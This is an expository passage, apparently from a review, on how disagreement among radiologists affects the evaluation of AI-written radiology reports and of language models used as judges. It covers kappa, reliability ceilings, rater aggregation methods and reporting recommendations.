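*Evaluation of radiology residents' reporting skills using large language models* (Atsukawa, Tatekawa and colleagues, 2025) compared first-year residents' drafts with the final reports at a hospital in Osaka. Two board-certified radiologists independently judged the same 100 CT and MRI reports on six yes-or-no criteria. The table gives Cohen's kappa between the two radiologists and between GPT-4o and each of them.

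| What the final version changed | The two radiologists | GPT-4o with each radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Added a positive finding that the draft lacked | 0.90 | 0.72 and 0.70 |
| Deleted a finding | 0.93 | 0.67 and 0.67 |
| Added a negative finding, such as "no metastases" | 0.90 | 0.40 and 0.43 |
| Corrected the wording of a finding | 0.92 | 0.41 and 0.42 |
| Corrected the interpretation or diagnosis | 0.84 | 0.29 and 0.43 |
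| Added a recommendation for a test or treatment | 1.00 | 0.74 and 0.74 |

The eight New York radiologists did nearly the same task with breast imaging reports, also with the edits highlighted in colour, but their alphas were only 0.57 to 0.77. The questions probably explain much of the difference. The New York raters had to distinguish important changes from stylistic preferences, whereas in Osaka any added finding counted. The radiologist who signed the report had already decided that the draft needed the change, so the raters only had to recognise what kind of change it was.

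This makes the criteria easy to apply but limits what they measure. A resident whose supervisor adds every harmless cyst will score worse than an equally good resident whose supervisor doesn't, and the 23 radiologists who signed the reports in the Osaka dataset may differ in such habits. The two raters worked in the same hospital and may have shared its habits. The kappa of 1.00 is based on very few "yes" answers. For that criterion, GPT-4o matched the radiologists on 98% of reports with a kappa of 0.74, which implies that the radiologists answered "yes" for only about four of the 100 reports.

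Clear criteria did not ensure that language models agreed with radiologists. GPT-4o did best of the three models that Atsukawa and colleagues tested. Claude 3 Opus agreed with one radiologist about added findings on only 39% of reports, for a kappa of −0.23. A model that answered "yes" too often would have a kappa near zero, so a value this low suggests a mix-up. The models received the reports in spreadsheet files, and Claude may have matched drafts to the wrong final versions.

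### Seventeen radiologists checking suggested labels

In *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease*, Wei, Flanders and colleagues (2026) also gave their raters a narrow task. Two language models had turned the original reports of 1,000 chest X-rays into labels from a list of 12, such as "pneumothorax" or "lung nodule". Seventeen chest radiologists from ten institutions in four countries then looked at the X-rays and the suggested labels, but not the reports. Three of them judged the labels for each X-ray, choosing "agree all", "agree mostly" or "disagree". The radiologists didn't use "agree mostly" and "disagree" consistently, so Wei and colleagues merged the two. Kappa was 0.622.

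That figure overstates how well the radiologists agreed with each other, because it compares each one with the majority of the three, including that radiologist's own vote. When three radiologists split two to one, only one of them disagrees with the majority, but two of the three possible pairs disagree. So if s is the share of X-rays with a split vote:

disagreement with the majority = s / 3

disagreement between two radiologists = 2s / 3

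Three people tossing coins would reach a kappa of 0.5 against their own majority. The radiologists' kappa of 0.622 against their majority implies that two of them gave the same verdict on about 64% of the X-rays, with a kappa of only about 0.25 between them.

One reason is that a single doubtful label was enough to rule out "agree all", and an X-ray could have several suggested labels. The doubtful label was often airspace opacity, a broad term for areas where something other than air fills the lung. The labelling model was told to count pneumonia, bleeding and partial lung collapse as examples, and the final annotations included airspace opacity for 85% of the X-rays. The kappa for this label, again measured against the majority, was 0.484, compared with roughly 0.43 for random labelling at the same rate.

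Agreement on the other findings was better, with kappas from 0.634 for enlarged lymph nodes to 0.809 for hiatal hernia. These kappas also measure agreement with the majority, but Wei and colleagues also list Gwet's AC1, which seems to compare the radiologists directly with one another. Pleural effusion and an enlarged heart were each present in nearly half the X-rays, so AC1 and kappa should be almost equal if they compare the same ratings. But AC1 was 0.667 for pleural effusion and 0.633 for an enlarged heart, while kappa was 0.756 and 0.759. An AC1 of about 0.65 is still respectable for radiologists from four countries.

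Some of that agreement may arise because all three radiologists started from the same list of suggestions. Anyone who chose "agree all" kept the list unchanged. For the others, GPT-4o revised it based on their written comments, so the human ratings also depended partly on a language model.

### Two annotators and 500 AI reports

In the RadJEPA study, two annotators graded AI-written reports from 0 to 5 and reached a weighted kappa of 0.91, the best agreement among raters using a graded quality scale in these studies. Most of the scores were between 3 and 5, so little of this agreement can come from easy contrasts between terrible and perfect reports. If the scores had a standard deviation of about one point, this kappa implies an average squared gap of only 0.18 between the two annotators' scores, which means they would have given identical scores to at least 82% of the reports.

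The paper is less clear about what kind of experts agreed so well. It calls them "clinical annotators" in one place and refers to a "radiologist study" in another, and neither label shows how senior they were. Each grade had a written definition, which probably helped them agree. But two people can also reach this level of agreement by practising a scale together, and a third radiologist who hadn't might score quite differently.

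Three language models graded the same 500 reports. Their majority vote agreed with the humans at 0.84 on the full scale and 0.81 on acceptability, not far below the humans' agreement with each other. Results like these could tempt researchers to replace the second radiologist, or both, with a model.

### Three runs of one model

Bosbach, Heide and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptual proposal for LLM-generated FDG PET/CT follow-up reports in melanoma*, used doctors and language models both as writers and as raters. For each of three cases, the writers received an earlier report on a melanoma patient and a list of hypothetical changes since then, but no images. Three residents each wrote one report per case, and GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote three per case, for 27 reports in total.

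Three specialists from the researchers' institution and three from elsewhere rated all 27 reports without knowing who had written them. They answered yes or no to whether they agreed with the findings, the impression and the language, and whether the report would save time. They also guessed whether a human or a language model had written it. GPT-4o and Claude answered the same questions. Fleiss' kappa was 0.165 for the internal specialists, 0.371 for the external ones, 0.901 for Claude and 1.000 for GPT-4o.

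The figures for the models compare three runs of the same model. The human equivalent would be one doctor rating the reports three times, and doctors usually agree with themselves more than with colleagues. Bosbach and colleagues mention this doubt but still describe the models as substantially more consistent than the human groups.

GPT-4o got its perfect kappa by giving every report the same answers. In each of three runs, it answered "yes" to all four quality questions for all 27 reports and said that a language model had written every one. Authorship was the only question in the study with a known answer. Humans had written nine of the reports, so GPT-4o was wrong about a third of them in every run, and its consistent answers gave no information about which reports were human-written.

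Kappa should be undefined when raters give identical answers throughout. But the published values can be reproduced by pooling all five questions, which treats "yes" and "language model" as two labels on a single scale. A rater who always answers "yes" to the quality questions and "language model" to the authorship question then appears to be distinguishing between items.

Pooling also inflates the doctors' kappas. These imply that two internal specialists gave the same answer about 49% of the time and two external ones about 71%. If they had answered at random, at their group's own rates for each question, they would have matched about 56% and 72% of the time. So the doctors' kappas, low as they are, are not evidence that they agreed about which reports were good. The nine reports on each case were fairly similar, so there may have been few differences in quality to agree on.

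Treating runs as separate raters also distorts significance tests. Claude always approved the language of the 18 AI-written reports but objected in 5 of its 27 ratings of the nine human-written reports. Bosbach and colleagues give a p-value of 0.003 for the difference. But the five objections could come from as few as two reports, and comparing two of nine human reports with none of 18 AI reports would give a p-value of about 0.10.

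### Why repeatability says nothing about correctness

A rating can be broken down into three parts:

rating = true quality + the rater's bias + random noise

Running a model k times and averaging the results divides the variance of the noise by k but doesn't change the bias. If the bias is large, the average converges on a wrong value as k grows. Radiologists have different biases, so disagreement among them is a sign that at least some of them are wrong. Repeated runs of one model share the same bias, so differences between the runs don't reveal it.

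Repeatability also depends partly on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, traced 38% to 100% of the variation between runs to temperature. The models' strictness hardly changed with it. A researcher can therefore make a model look more reliable by lowering the temperature, without improving its judgments.

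A more repeatable model doesn't necessarily agree more closely with human raters. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compared two small models on general tasks. LLaMA-3-8B was fully consistent across three runs on 97.3% of items and Qwen2.5-7B on 92.3%, but LLaMA's scores correlated less with human ratings. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which a model that always prefers the first of two answers would be perfectly repeatable but useless as a rater.

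### What validation against radiologists can show

Comparing a model's ratings with those of radiologists is much more informative, because it can show that the model does the task roughly as they do. In *Multimodal Large Language Models for Prognostic Prediction in Cervical Cancer*, two senior radiologists independently rescored 18 of the 82 pairs of reports that Claude had graded. The paper says this rescoring tests only the comparison of two texts, not whether the reports matched the MRI scans.

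A model can also agree closely with radiologists just because nearly all the ratings fall in one category. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash graded 1,200 AI responses meant for patients. It matched each of three radiologists about 89% of the time, with AC1 between 0.882 and 0.893, and matched a panel of the same three and a senior colleague 90.5% of the time. For AC1 to be that close to the percent agreement, about 95% of the ratings must have been in one category, so a rater that approved everything might have done as well. The paper calls the model's rate of critical misses negligible because it passed only two inaccurate responses, 0.17% of the 1,200. The percentage of inaccurate responses that it passed would be a more useful measure, and could be much higher.

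The result also depends on which human standard the researchers choose. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a study in which a model agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts 51% of the time.

Validating a model against the raters it learned from is circular. A model tuned on one panel's scores will pick up that panel's strictness and its views on what matters, so its agreement with the panel shows that the tuning worked but can't show that the panel was right. A milder version of this problem occurs when researchers try several models and keep the one closest to their own radiologists, as Atsukawa and colleagues did in Osaka. The New York test of GPT-4o as a replacement rater has a similar limit.

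In *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation*, Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues (2026) measured how well a model tuned on one expert panel's scores agrees with another panel. They tuned Qwen3-30B, an open model, on 1,486 reports that experts had scored from 0 to 5, covering many types of scan and parts of the body. They tested it on new reports from the same collection and on a separate set of chest X-ray reports in which other experts had counted errors. The table gives the absolute value of Kendall's correlation with the experts, and includes GPT-4.1 mini, which received only written instructions.

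| Model rater | Same collection as the tuning data | Chest X-ray set |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, tuned | 0.578 | 0.185 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, not tuned | 0.447 | 0.371 |

The tuned model beat every other model rater on the collection it had learned from, but on the chest X-rays it did half as well as GPT-4.1 mini. Part of the drop must come from the change of task, since an overall score differs from a count of errors. GPT-4.1 mini's correlation also fell, but by only 0.08, compared with 0.39 for the tuned model. The reports changed along with the panel, so the experiment can't show how much of the tuned model's loss came from the first panel's habits and how much from the mix of scans in the first collection.

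Learning from a panel's examples doesn't always have this effect. When Bologna and colleagues added ten scored examples from the chest X-ray dataset to GPT-4.1 mini's instructions, the model's correlation improved on both datasets. Ten examples from the other dataset improved it only on that dataset.

Bologna and colleagues also tested the model raters on planted errors, which don't depend on a panel's ratings. They had GPT-4.1 insert one to three false findings into some reports and delete one to three findings from others, then asked the model raters to count the errors. GPT-4.1 mini's counts correlated with the true number at about 0.9 for false findings but only 0.75 for omissions. All the model raters undercounted omissions when a report had more than one. (GPT-4.1 also checked its own planted errors for plausibility, and an expert who read 100 of the altered reports found six implausible.)

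A model can also look better on such a check than when it is judged by its agreement with radiologists. In the ultrasound study by Lai and colleagues, the best tuned model detected planted errors with an accuracy of 0.931, compared with 0.939 for senior radiologists. But the radiologists, especially the senior ones, agreed with each other more than the models agreed with them.

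## What disagreement does to an AI evaluation, and how studies can allow for it

Disagreement among radiologists weakens some conclusions about AI systems much more than others. It can make an excellent automatic metric look mediocre, or hide most of the difference between two systems' error rates. But it may do hardly any harm when researchers only compare averages over hundreds of reports. Researchers can calculate the size of these effects with fairly simple formulas.

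### The ceiling on a metric's correlation

A radiologist's score for a report reflects partly what radiologists in general would think of it and partly noise, such as an overlooked error or a hasty judgment. Reliability is the share of the scores' variance that isn't noise. A metric's scores can be noisy too. Noise widens the spread of one set of scores without adding anything that the other set shares, so it pulls the correlation between them toward zero:

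observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the ratings × reliability of the metric)

Suppose the ratings have a reliability of 0.40, and a perfect metric gives every report the score that radiologists in general would give it. The true correlation and the metric's reliability are then both 1, but the observed correlation is √0.40, or about 0.63. If the metric uses a language model whose scores vary from run to run, with a reliability of 0.80, the highest correlation it could reach falls to √(0.40 × 0.80), or about 0.57. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) uses the same formula for neural networks that predict how authentic people find an image.

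Two radiologists with a reliability of 0.40 correlate with each other at only 0.40, while a perfect metric would correlate with either of them at 0.63. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) makes the same point about essay graders, and adds that agreement between noisier graders is likely to fall further below this ceiling.

In the CT benchmark by Corbière and colleagues, two radiologists agreed on significant errors with a tau-b of 0.40. Tau-b is not a reliability coefficient, so it can't go straight into the formula. If the radiologists' scores were normally distributed, 0.40 would correspond to an ordinary correlation of about 0.59. The ceiling would then be 0.77, or about 0.56 when converted back to tau. RadMatch reached 0.45, about 0.11 below that ceiling. The conversion is rough because error counts are small whole numbers with many ties.

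The ceiling also drops when an AI system's reports are all about equally good, because reliability falls. In *TS-Skill* (2026), experts accepted or rejected questions that three language models had written about time series. Krippendorff's alpha was lower for the better models, falling from 0.246 to 0.107 to −0.011, although raw agreement was above 89%. Radiologists may therefore look less reliable when the AI reports they judge are better.

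Researchers can estimate the ceiling from the ratings themselves. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, takes the variance of the reports' average scores, subtracts the part expected from raters' disagreement about each report, and divides the result by the original variance. The ceiling is the square root of this ratio. Cumlin tested the method by splitting the raters of speech clips, films and music in half. The square of the estimated ceiling should match the correlation between the halves, and it came close. The two values were 0.798 and 0.801 for one set of speech clips, and 0.258 and 0.297 for the set with the worst match.

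Cumlin recommends at least 50 items with at least three ratings each. The CT benchmark had plenty of reports but only two raters for each, as did RadRef and RadEvalX.

Some researchers divide a metric's observed correlation by the ceiling to estimate what the correlation would be if the ratings had no noise. A correlation of 0.50 under a ceiling of 0.63 becomes 0.79. But small studies measure reliability imprecisely. If the reliability could be between 0.20 and 0.60, the corrected correlation could be between 0.65 and 1.12, and correlations above 1 are impossible. *Measured or Real?* (2026) advises correcting only if both reliabilities pass a significance test, and then using the upper end of each one's confidence interval. That way, any mistake tends to make the correction too small.

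### Averaging several raters

Averaging cancels some of the noise. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k raters, where ρ is the reliability of one:

reliability of the average = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The table applies it to raters with reliabilities of 0.40 and 0.21. The second value is the intraclass correlation for a single reader's error counts in the study by Schwartz and colleagues.

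| Raters per report | Reliability (ρ = 0.40) | Ceiling | Reliability (ρ = 0.21) | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| 15 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

Most of the benefit of adding raters comes from the first few, unless single ratings are very unreliable. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), where people rated how safe streets looked, a single rating had a reliability of 0.138. The ceiling rose from 0.366 with one rating to 0.780 with ten and 0.870 with twenty.

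The formula assumes that each rater's noise is independent of the others', but lasting differences in standards don't behave like independent noise. Suppose two of three radiologists always count a missing minor finding as an error and the third never does. If the three rate the reports repeatedly, their average becomes more precise, but it settles on a mixture of the two standards that none of them holds. A panel with one strict radiologist and two lenient ones would settle on a different average. More ratings from the same people can't remove this difference, because it comes from who is on each panel.

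The formula also counts agreement that comes from a shared house style as reliability. If the average score from six radiologists in one department has a reliability of 0.80, six of their colleagues would probably give similar averages, but radiologists elsewhere might not.

Shared mistakes also reduce what an additional rater is worth. If the errors of any two raters correlate at c, then k raters are worth only this many independent ones:

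effective number of raters = k / (1 + (k − 1)c)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how much shared errors reduce the value of a panel of nine language models. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. Even a hundred equally correlated judges would be equivalent to only about 2.5 independent ones. Radiologists may make less correlated errors, but they are still likely to miss the same hard-to-see mistakes in a report.

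### Missed errors make systems look alike

Raters can also distort a comparison when they agree perfectly, if they overlook the same errors. Suppose that radiologists check each report and either flag it as faulty or pass it. Their sensitivity is the share of faulty reports that they flag, and their specificity is the share of sound reports that they pass. The rate of faulty reports that a study observes is then:

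observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Raters with a sensitivity of 0.50 and a specificity of 0.95 catch half the faulty reports and wrongly flag one sound report in 20. If 10% of system A's reports are faulty, the raters correctly flag 5% of its reports and wrongly flag 4.5%, for a total of 9.5%. If 14% of system B's reports are faulty, they correctly flag 7% and wrongly flag 4.3%, for a total of 11.3%. The measured difference between the systems is therefore 1.8 percentage points, although the true difference is 4.

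The second system's observed rate minus the first's gives the general rule:

observed difference = true difference × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The factor here is 0.45. A smaller difference is also harder to distinguish from chance. To have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, a study would need about 4,500 reports from each system with these raters, compared with about 1,000 with perfect raters.

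The assumed sensitivity is not unusually low. In the Guangzhou study of planted errors, the four residents found 45% of the errors and the four seniors found 81%. If each false alarm fell on a different clean report, the residents wrongly flagged 7.5% of those reports and the seniors 7%. The measured difference between A and B would shrink to 1.5 points with raters like the residents and to 3.0 with raters like the seniors.

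The same seniors would report 14.4% of A's reports as faulty when only 10% were. The less accurate raters in the first example came within half a point of the true rate, but only because their false alarms happened to nearly equal the errors they missed. A plausible observed rate is therefore not evidence that the raters are accurate.

If researchers know the sensitivity and specificity, they can reverse the calculation:

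true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For system A, this gives (0.095 − 0.05) / 0.45 = 10%, which is the true rate. The formula comes from epidemiology and dates from 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends using it with a confidence interval when language models do the rating, and the arithmetic is the same for radiologists. One way to measure sensitivity and specificity is to plant errors in reports, if those errors resemble the ones AI systems make.

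The correction can also increase the error. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that comparisons between two systems are especially fragile, because the raters may not detect both systems' errors equally well. Suppose that system B writes so fluently that radiologists catch only 30% of its faulty reports. They would flag 8.5% of B's reports and 9.5% of A's, so B would look better even though it is worse. If the researchers then corrected both results with the sensitivity they had measured on A's reports, B's apparent lead would grow from 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points.

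Fiedler had language models judge two other models' answers to biology questions. For one judge, sensitivity plus specificity minus one was 0.38 on the first model's answers but 0.09 on the second's. A correction that assumed detection was equal for both models gave a confident result in the wrong direction. Researchers therefore need to measure detection separately for each system, which takes more planted errors and more of the radiologists' time.

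### One report or two systems

When researchers compare two systems, they average over many reports, and the raters' independent noise mostly cancels. Suppose radiologists score reports from 1 to 5, with a standard deviation of one point and a reliability of 0.40. A single report's score then has a typical error of 0.77 points from noise, so a report with a 4 might well deserve a 3 or a 5, and scoring other reports doesn't reduce that error. But if the radiologists rate 400 reports from each system, the difference between the averages has a standard error of only 0.07 points, and a true difference of 0.2 will usually be clear.

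This is how the Moffitt radiologists could share a clear preference against GPT-4.1 while hardly agreeing about individual cases. Low agreement on individual cases is harmless if a study compares averages, the noise is independent from report to report, and the same raters judge both systems.

Raters bias an evaluation when their standards favour one system's style. If most of the panel dislikes long lists and one system writes them, the preference affects the score of every report that system writes, and rating 4,000 reports instead of 400 won't remove the bias. Averages also don't help in deciding whether a particular report is safe to send, or which of two drafts is better for one patient. A model trained on the raters' labels can average out scattered mistakes but will learn consistent ones.

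Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, describe human ratings as unbiased but noisy and automatic metrics as biased but steady. They measured how often each method picked the wrong system from a pair of machine translation systems, according to human judgments. The metric BERTScore disagreed with the humans on 10.2% of the pairs, and a fresh sample of human judgments disagreed on 6.5%. For summarisation systems, whose task is closer to writing an impression, the metric ROUGE disagreed on 29.6%. Nearly all of that came from bias, so testing ROUGE on more summaries would not have helped.

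Wei and Jia found that automatic metrics can beat human raters at identifying the better of two systems when there are few human judgments or the systems are very similar. A small panel of radiologists therefore isn't necessarily a better guide than a metric.

A team that can collect 600 ratings per system has to choose between more reports and more raters per report. With a reliability of 0.40, one rating on each of 600 reports gives a system's average a standard error of 0.041 points. Three ratings on each of 200 reports give 0.055, because differences between reports average out less with fewer reports. More reports are therefore better for comparing averages, but a study with one rating per report cannot measure agreement. A sensible compromise is to have one radiologist rate most of the reports and at least three rate a random subset.

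The best balance between items and raters changes if researchers want to know how opinion divides. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated comparisons of two models with data on toxic comments, chatbot safety and job-related tweets. On every dataset, a thousand ratings or fewer were enough to compare the models on at least one measure, but nearly always with more than ten raters per item. Korn and Welty's summary of this work, *Building better AI benchmarks* (2026), recommends more items for checking a model against the majority vote and more raters per item for capturing the range of opinion. Ten radiologists per report would be expensive, and the result may not apply to radiology, because whether a report missed a fracture is probably less a matter of opinion than whether a comment is toxic.

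Those simulations treated every rating as independent. A later study, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026), accounted for the fact that each person rates many items and has the same habits throughout. With this change, the p-value for one comparison based on 5,000 ratings of chatbot conversations rose from 0.019 to 0.045. For toxic comments, the number of ratings needed for a significant result on the same measure rose from 500 to 2,500. The p-values in the Moffitt study are too small because they were also calculated as if every rating were independent.

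### Voting, discussion and written rules

Majority vote is the simplest way to turn several judgments into one label. It removes isolated mistakes, but also correct findings that only one radiologist noticed. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* warns that majority vote may miss findings that are hard to see but critical.

The table shows how much the rule matters when three raters like those in the earlier example, with a sensitivity of 0.50 and a specificity of 0.95, check each report and make independent mistakes. The last column gives the number of reports per system needed for an 80% chance of a significant result.

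| Rule for calling a report faulty | Sensitivity | Specificity | Observed rates for A and B (true rates 10% and 14%) | Reports needed per system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist flags it | 0.50 | 0.95 | 9.5% and 11.3% | 4,500 |
| At least two of three flag it | 0.50 | 0.99 | 5.7% and 7.6% | 2,500 |
| At least one of three flags it | 0.88 | 0.86 | 21.6% and 24.5% | 3,200 |
| At least one of three flags it and a perfect check confirms it | 0.88 | 1.00 | 8.8% and 12.3% | 1,200 |

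Majority vote removes nearly all the false alarms but doesn't raise sensitivity. If each radiologist caught only 40% of the faulty reports, the majority would catch 35%. Collecting every flag and checking each one works much better, because it's easier to confirm an error that someone has pointed out than to find it. The last row is a best case, because real checks are imperfect and radiologists may accept a colleague's flag too readily.

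Discussion is one way to do that checking. In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (Duggan, Reicher and colleagues, 2021), six radiologists read 1,100 chest X-rays for six findings, first alone and then in two panels of three that discussed their disagreements online. Majority votes were more reproducible than individual readings for all six findings. Discussion settled most disagreements within two rounds and improved reproducibility further for some findings. Using two panels is a strength because each panel's consensus can be checked against the other's.

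A consensus can reflect the most senior or most persistent person in the discussion, and the final label doesn't show whether that happened. Letting one senior radiologist decide makes this problem worse, because it replaces the panel's disagreement with one person's standard. Some studies also don't report how much the experts disagreed. For *Diagnostic Performance of ChatGPT-4o in Analyzing Oral Mucosal Lesions*, five experts had to agree unanimously on each image, and the researchers kept no individual ratings. In *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Dental Expertise in Diagnosing Periapical Pathosis*, three radiologists judged every image independently before discussing their differences, which would have been enough to calculate reliability, but the paper calls reliability testing "not applicable" because the final standard was a consensus.

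Written criteria and training help prevent disagreement, and they work best when the criteria describe something visible. In *Inter- and Intra-Observer Agreement When Using a Diagnostic Labeling Scheme*, six radiologists with one to sixteen years of experience labelled 100 chest X-rays twice with a fixed set of terms. They agreed most on broad, descriptive labels, and the less experienced radiologists had trouble with labels that required a specific interpretation. Researchers evaluating AI reports could therefore ask radiologists whether a finding is missing before asking whether its absence matters.

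Training raters can hide a disagreement that will return in practice. If a guide tells raters to ignore missing incidental findings, they will agree about reports that omit them. Radiologists who never read the guide may still object to such reports when a hospital starts using the system. An untrained panel, like the one at Moffitt, gives a better idea of how users will react, while a trained panel gives a more precise measure of how well reports meet the guide's criteria.

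### Estimating each rater's accuracy

Majority vote counts every rater equally. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene proposed a method that gives more weight to accurate raters without knowing the right answers in advance. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), they wanted to work out patients' true responses from the answers clinics recorded.

For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a report is faulty, the method usually starts with the majority vote as a provisional answer. It then estimates each rater's sensitivity and specificity against that answer, and the overall share of faulty reports. From these estimates it calculates the probability that each report is faulty, giving more weight to the more accurate raters. These probabilities replace the provisional answer, and the steps repeat until the numbers stop changing. *Ensemble learning using individual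 neonatal data for seizure detection* (2022) sets out these steps for combining computer models that detect seizures. With more than two labels, the method estimates how often each rater confuses each label with each of the others.

Suppose that a fifth of the reports are faulty and that all three raters have a specificity of 0.95, but one has a sensitivity of 0.90 and the others 0.50. Only the sensitive rater flags a certain report. Majority vote would pass it. The method multiplies the prior odds by what each judgment contributes:

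odds that the report is faulty = (0.20 / 0.80) × (0.90 / 0.05) × (0.50 / 0.95)² ≈ 1.25

That is a probability of about 55%. Approval from the two radiologists who passed the report is only weak evidence that it has no faults, because they pass half of all faulty reports.

The method assumes that the raters' mistakes are independent, given the true answer. If two radiologists share a house style and a third doesn't, the two will agree more often, and the calculation will tend to rate them as accurate and the third as unreliable. It can't distinguish a minority that is wrong from a minority with better judgment. It also ignores the difficulty of each report, although *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an extension called GLAD that estimates difficulty as well.

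Without outside information, the method needs at least three raters. Two raters' judgments form a table with four cells, which provides three independent numbers, but the method has to estimate five: the share of faulty reports and two accuracy figures for each rater. Three raters provide seven independent numbers for seven unknowns. Several of the radiology studies had only two raters, so they could not have used the method.

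Radiology researchers have used it for simpler labels. *CLiP, catheter and line position dataset* used a modified version of Dawid and Skene's method to combine trained labellers' records of the position of tubes and lines on chest X-rays. Experienced labellers then reviewed 5,100 of the combined labels and found discrepancies in about 15%, an error rate that the calculation alone would not have revealed. The team fed the reviewed labels back into the model to improve it.

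### Keeping the disagreement in the label

All these methods produce one answer per report, or are commonly used that way. A study can instead keep the spread of judgments. If two of six radiologists call an omission significant, the label becomes 33% instead of "not significant". *The problem with the ‘truth’* proposes such labels for endometriosis scans, where experts often express degrees of suspicion.

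Allowing for disagreement matters most when experts are evenly split. If half of all radiologists would accept a report and half would reject it, and the answer key is a single radiologist's verdict, an expert will match the key no more often than a random guesser. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) makes this argument about medical benchmarks in general. Leaving out the split cases makes the scores look better but restricts the test to easier material. *An artificial intelligence model of whole-slide pathology specimens* used the share of six experts' votes as a graded score and dropped tied cases from its accuracy figures.

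Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) developed a fuller method for dermatology in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*. They tested AI systems that suggested diagnoses from photographs of skin, choosing among 419 possible conditions. For each case, several dermatologists had ranked the conditions they considered likely. Earlier studies had combined these rankings by giving a condition one point for each first place, half a point for each second place and a third of a point for each third place, then taking the condition with the most points as the truth.

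Stutz and colleagues replaced this single truth with a range of possible ones. For each case, they used a statistical model to turn the dermatologists' lists into 1,000 versions of how plausible each condition was. The label's certainty was the share of versions in which the same condition came first, so 600 out of 1,000 meant 60%. They then scored each AI system against every version and called the average score uncertainty-adjusted accuracy.

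In one case, six dermatologists were divided mainly between a hemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, and a melanoma. One AI system included the hemangioma in its top three diagnoses but not the melanoma, and another included both. Both systems would have been right if hemangioma had been the only label. When they were scored against the dermatologists' range of labels, the first got 0.70 and the second 1.00. These scores better reflect the risk of leaving out a melanoma.

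At least a quarter of the cases had considerable uncertainty about the leading diagnosis. One system's accuracy varied by up to 4 percentage points depending on which plausible set of labels the researchers used, and the older scoring method typically overestimated performance. The ranking of the systems also changed when they had to match all the leading diagnoses instead of just the first. A two-point difference between systems on one set of labels might therefore not hold on another plausible set, although it could if both systems' scores rise and fall together.

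The method requires an assumption about how much to trust the dermatologists. Stutz and colleagues showed results for a range of trust levels rather than estimating one. At complete trust, the uncertainty disappears by construction. The model also assumes that the dermatologists judged independently, and it doesn't separate mistakes from cases that can't be settled from a photograph. Stutz and colleagues discussed especially uncertain cases with two dermatologists, who attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive images and only a little to mistakes.

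*Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Stutz and colleagues, 2023) shows how majority labels can hide disagreement among experts. It studies systems that list possible diagnoses, with a guarantee that the list will include the right one a certain share of the time. When the researchers set the lists to cover 72% of the majority-vote labels, coverage of the experts' actual opinions fell short by 10% on average. Drawing labels at random in proportion to the experts' opinions closed the gap.

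Radiology researchers could use the same idea for judgments such as whether an error is significant. They would draw one radiologist's verdict at random for each error, calculate each system's error rate, and repeat this many times to see how much the comparison between systems depends on whose verdicts they drew. But they would need enough raters to estimate how judgments vary. If one of three radiologists calls an error significant, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all radiologists who would do so runs from about 1% to 91%. The method also gives a careless slip the same weight as a considered minority opinion, so it works best after raters have had a chance to correct their slips.

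### What a study should report

Basic information about raters is often missing. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* examined 167 datasets used to test AI systems for eye images. About a third didn't specify how many people had graded the images, and most descriptions of the graders gave little idea of their experience. A study that uses radiologists' judgments as ground truth should report:

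- how many radiologists judged each report, their seniority and departments, and whether they saw the image, a reference report or only the text
- every rater's judgments from before any discussion, under a code that identifies the same rater throughout
- percent agreement and a chance-corrected statistic with its exact type and confidence interval, together with the raw table of who gave which label
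- how often raters repeated their own judgments when they saw some of the reports again
- how many planted errors they caught and how many sound reports they wrongly flagged, separately for each system
- the estimated ceiling beside any correlation between a metric and the raters
- confidence intervals that allow for the choice of raters as well as the choice of reports
- whether the conclusion changes under another voting rule, or when reports with high and low agreement are analysed separately, as *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) does for language models that act as judges
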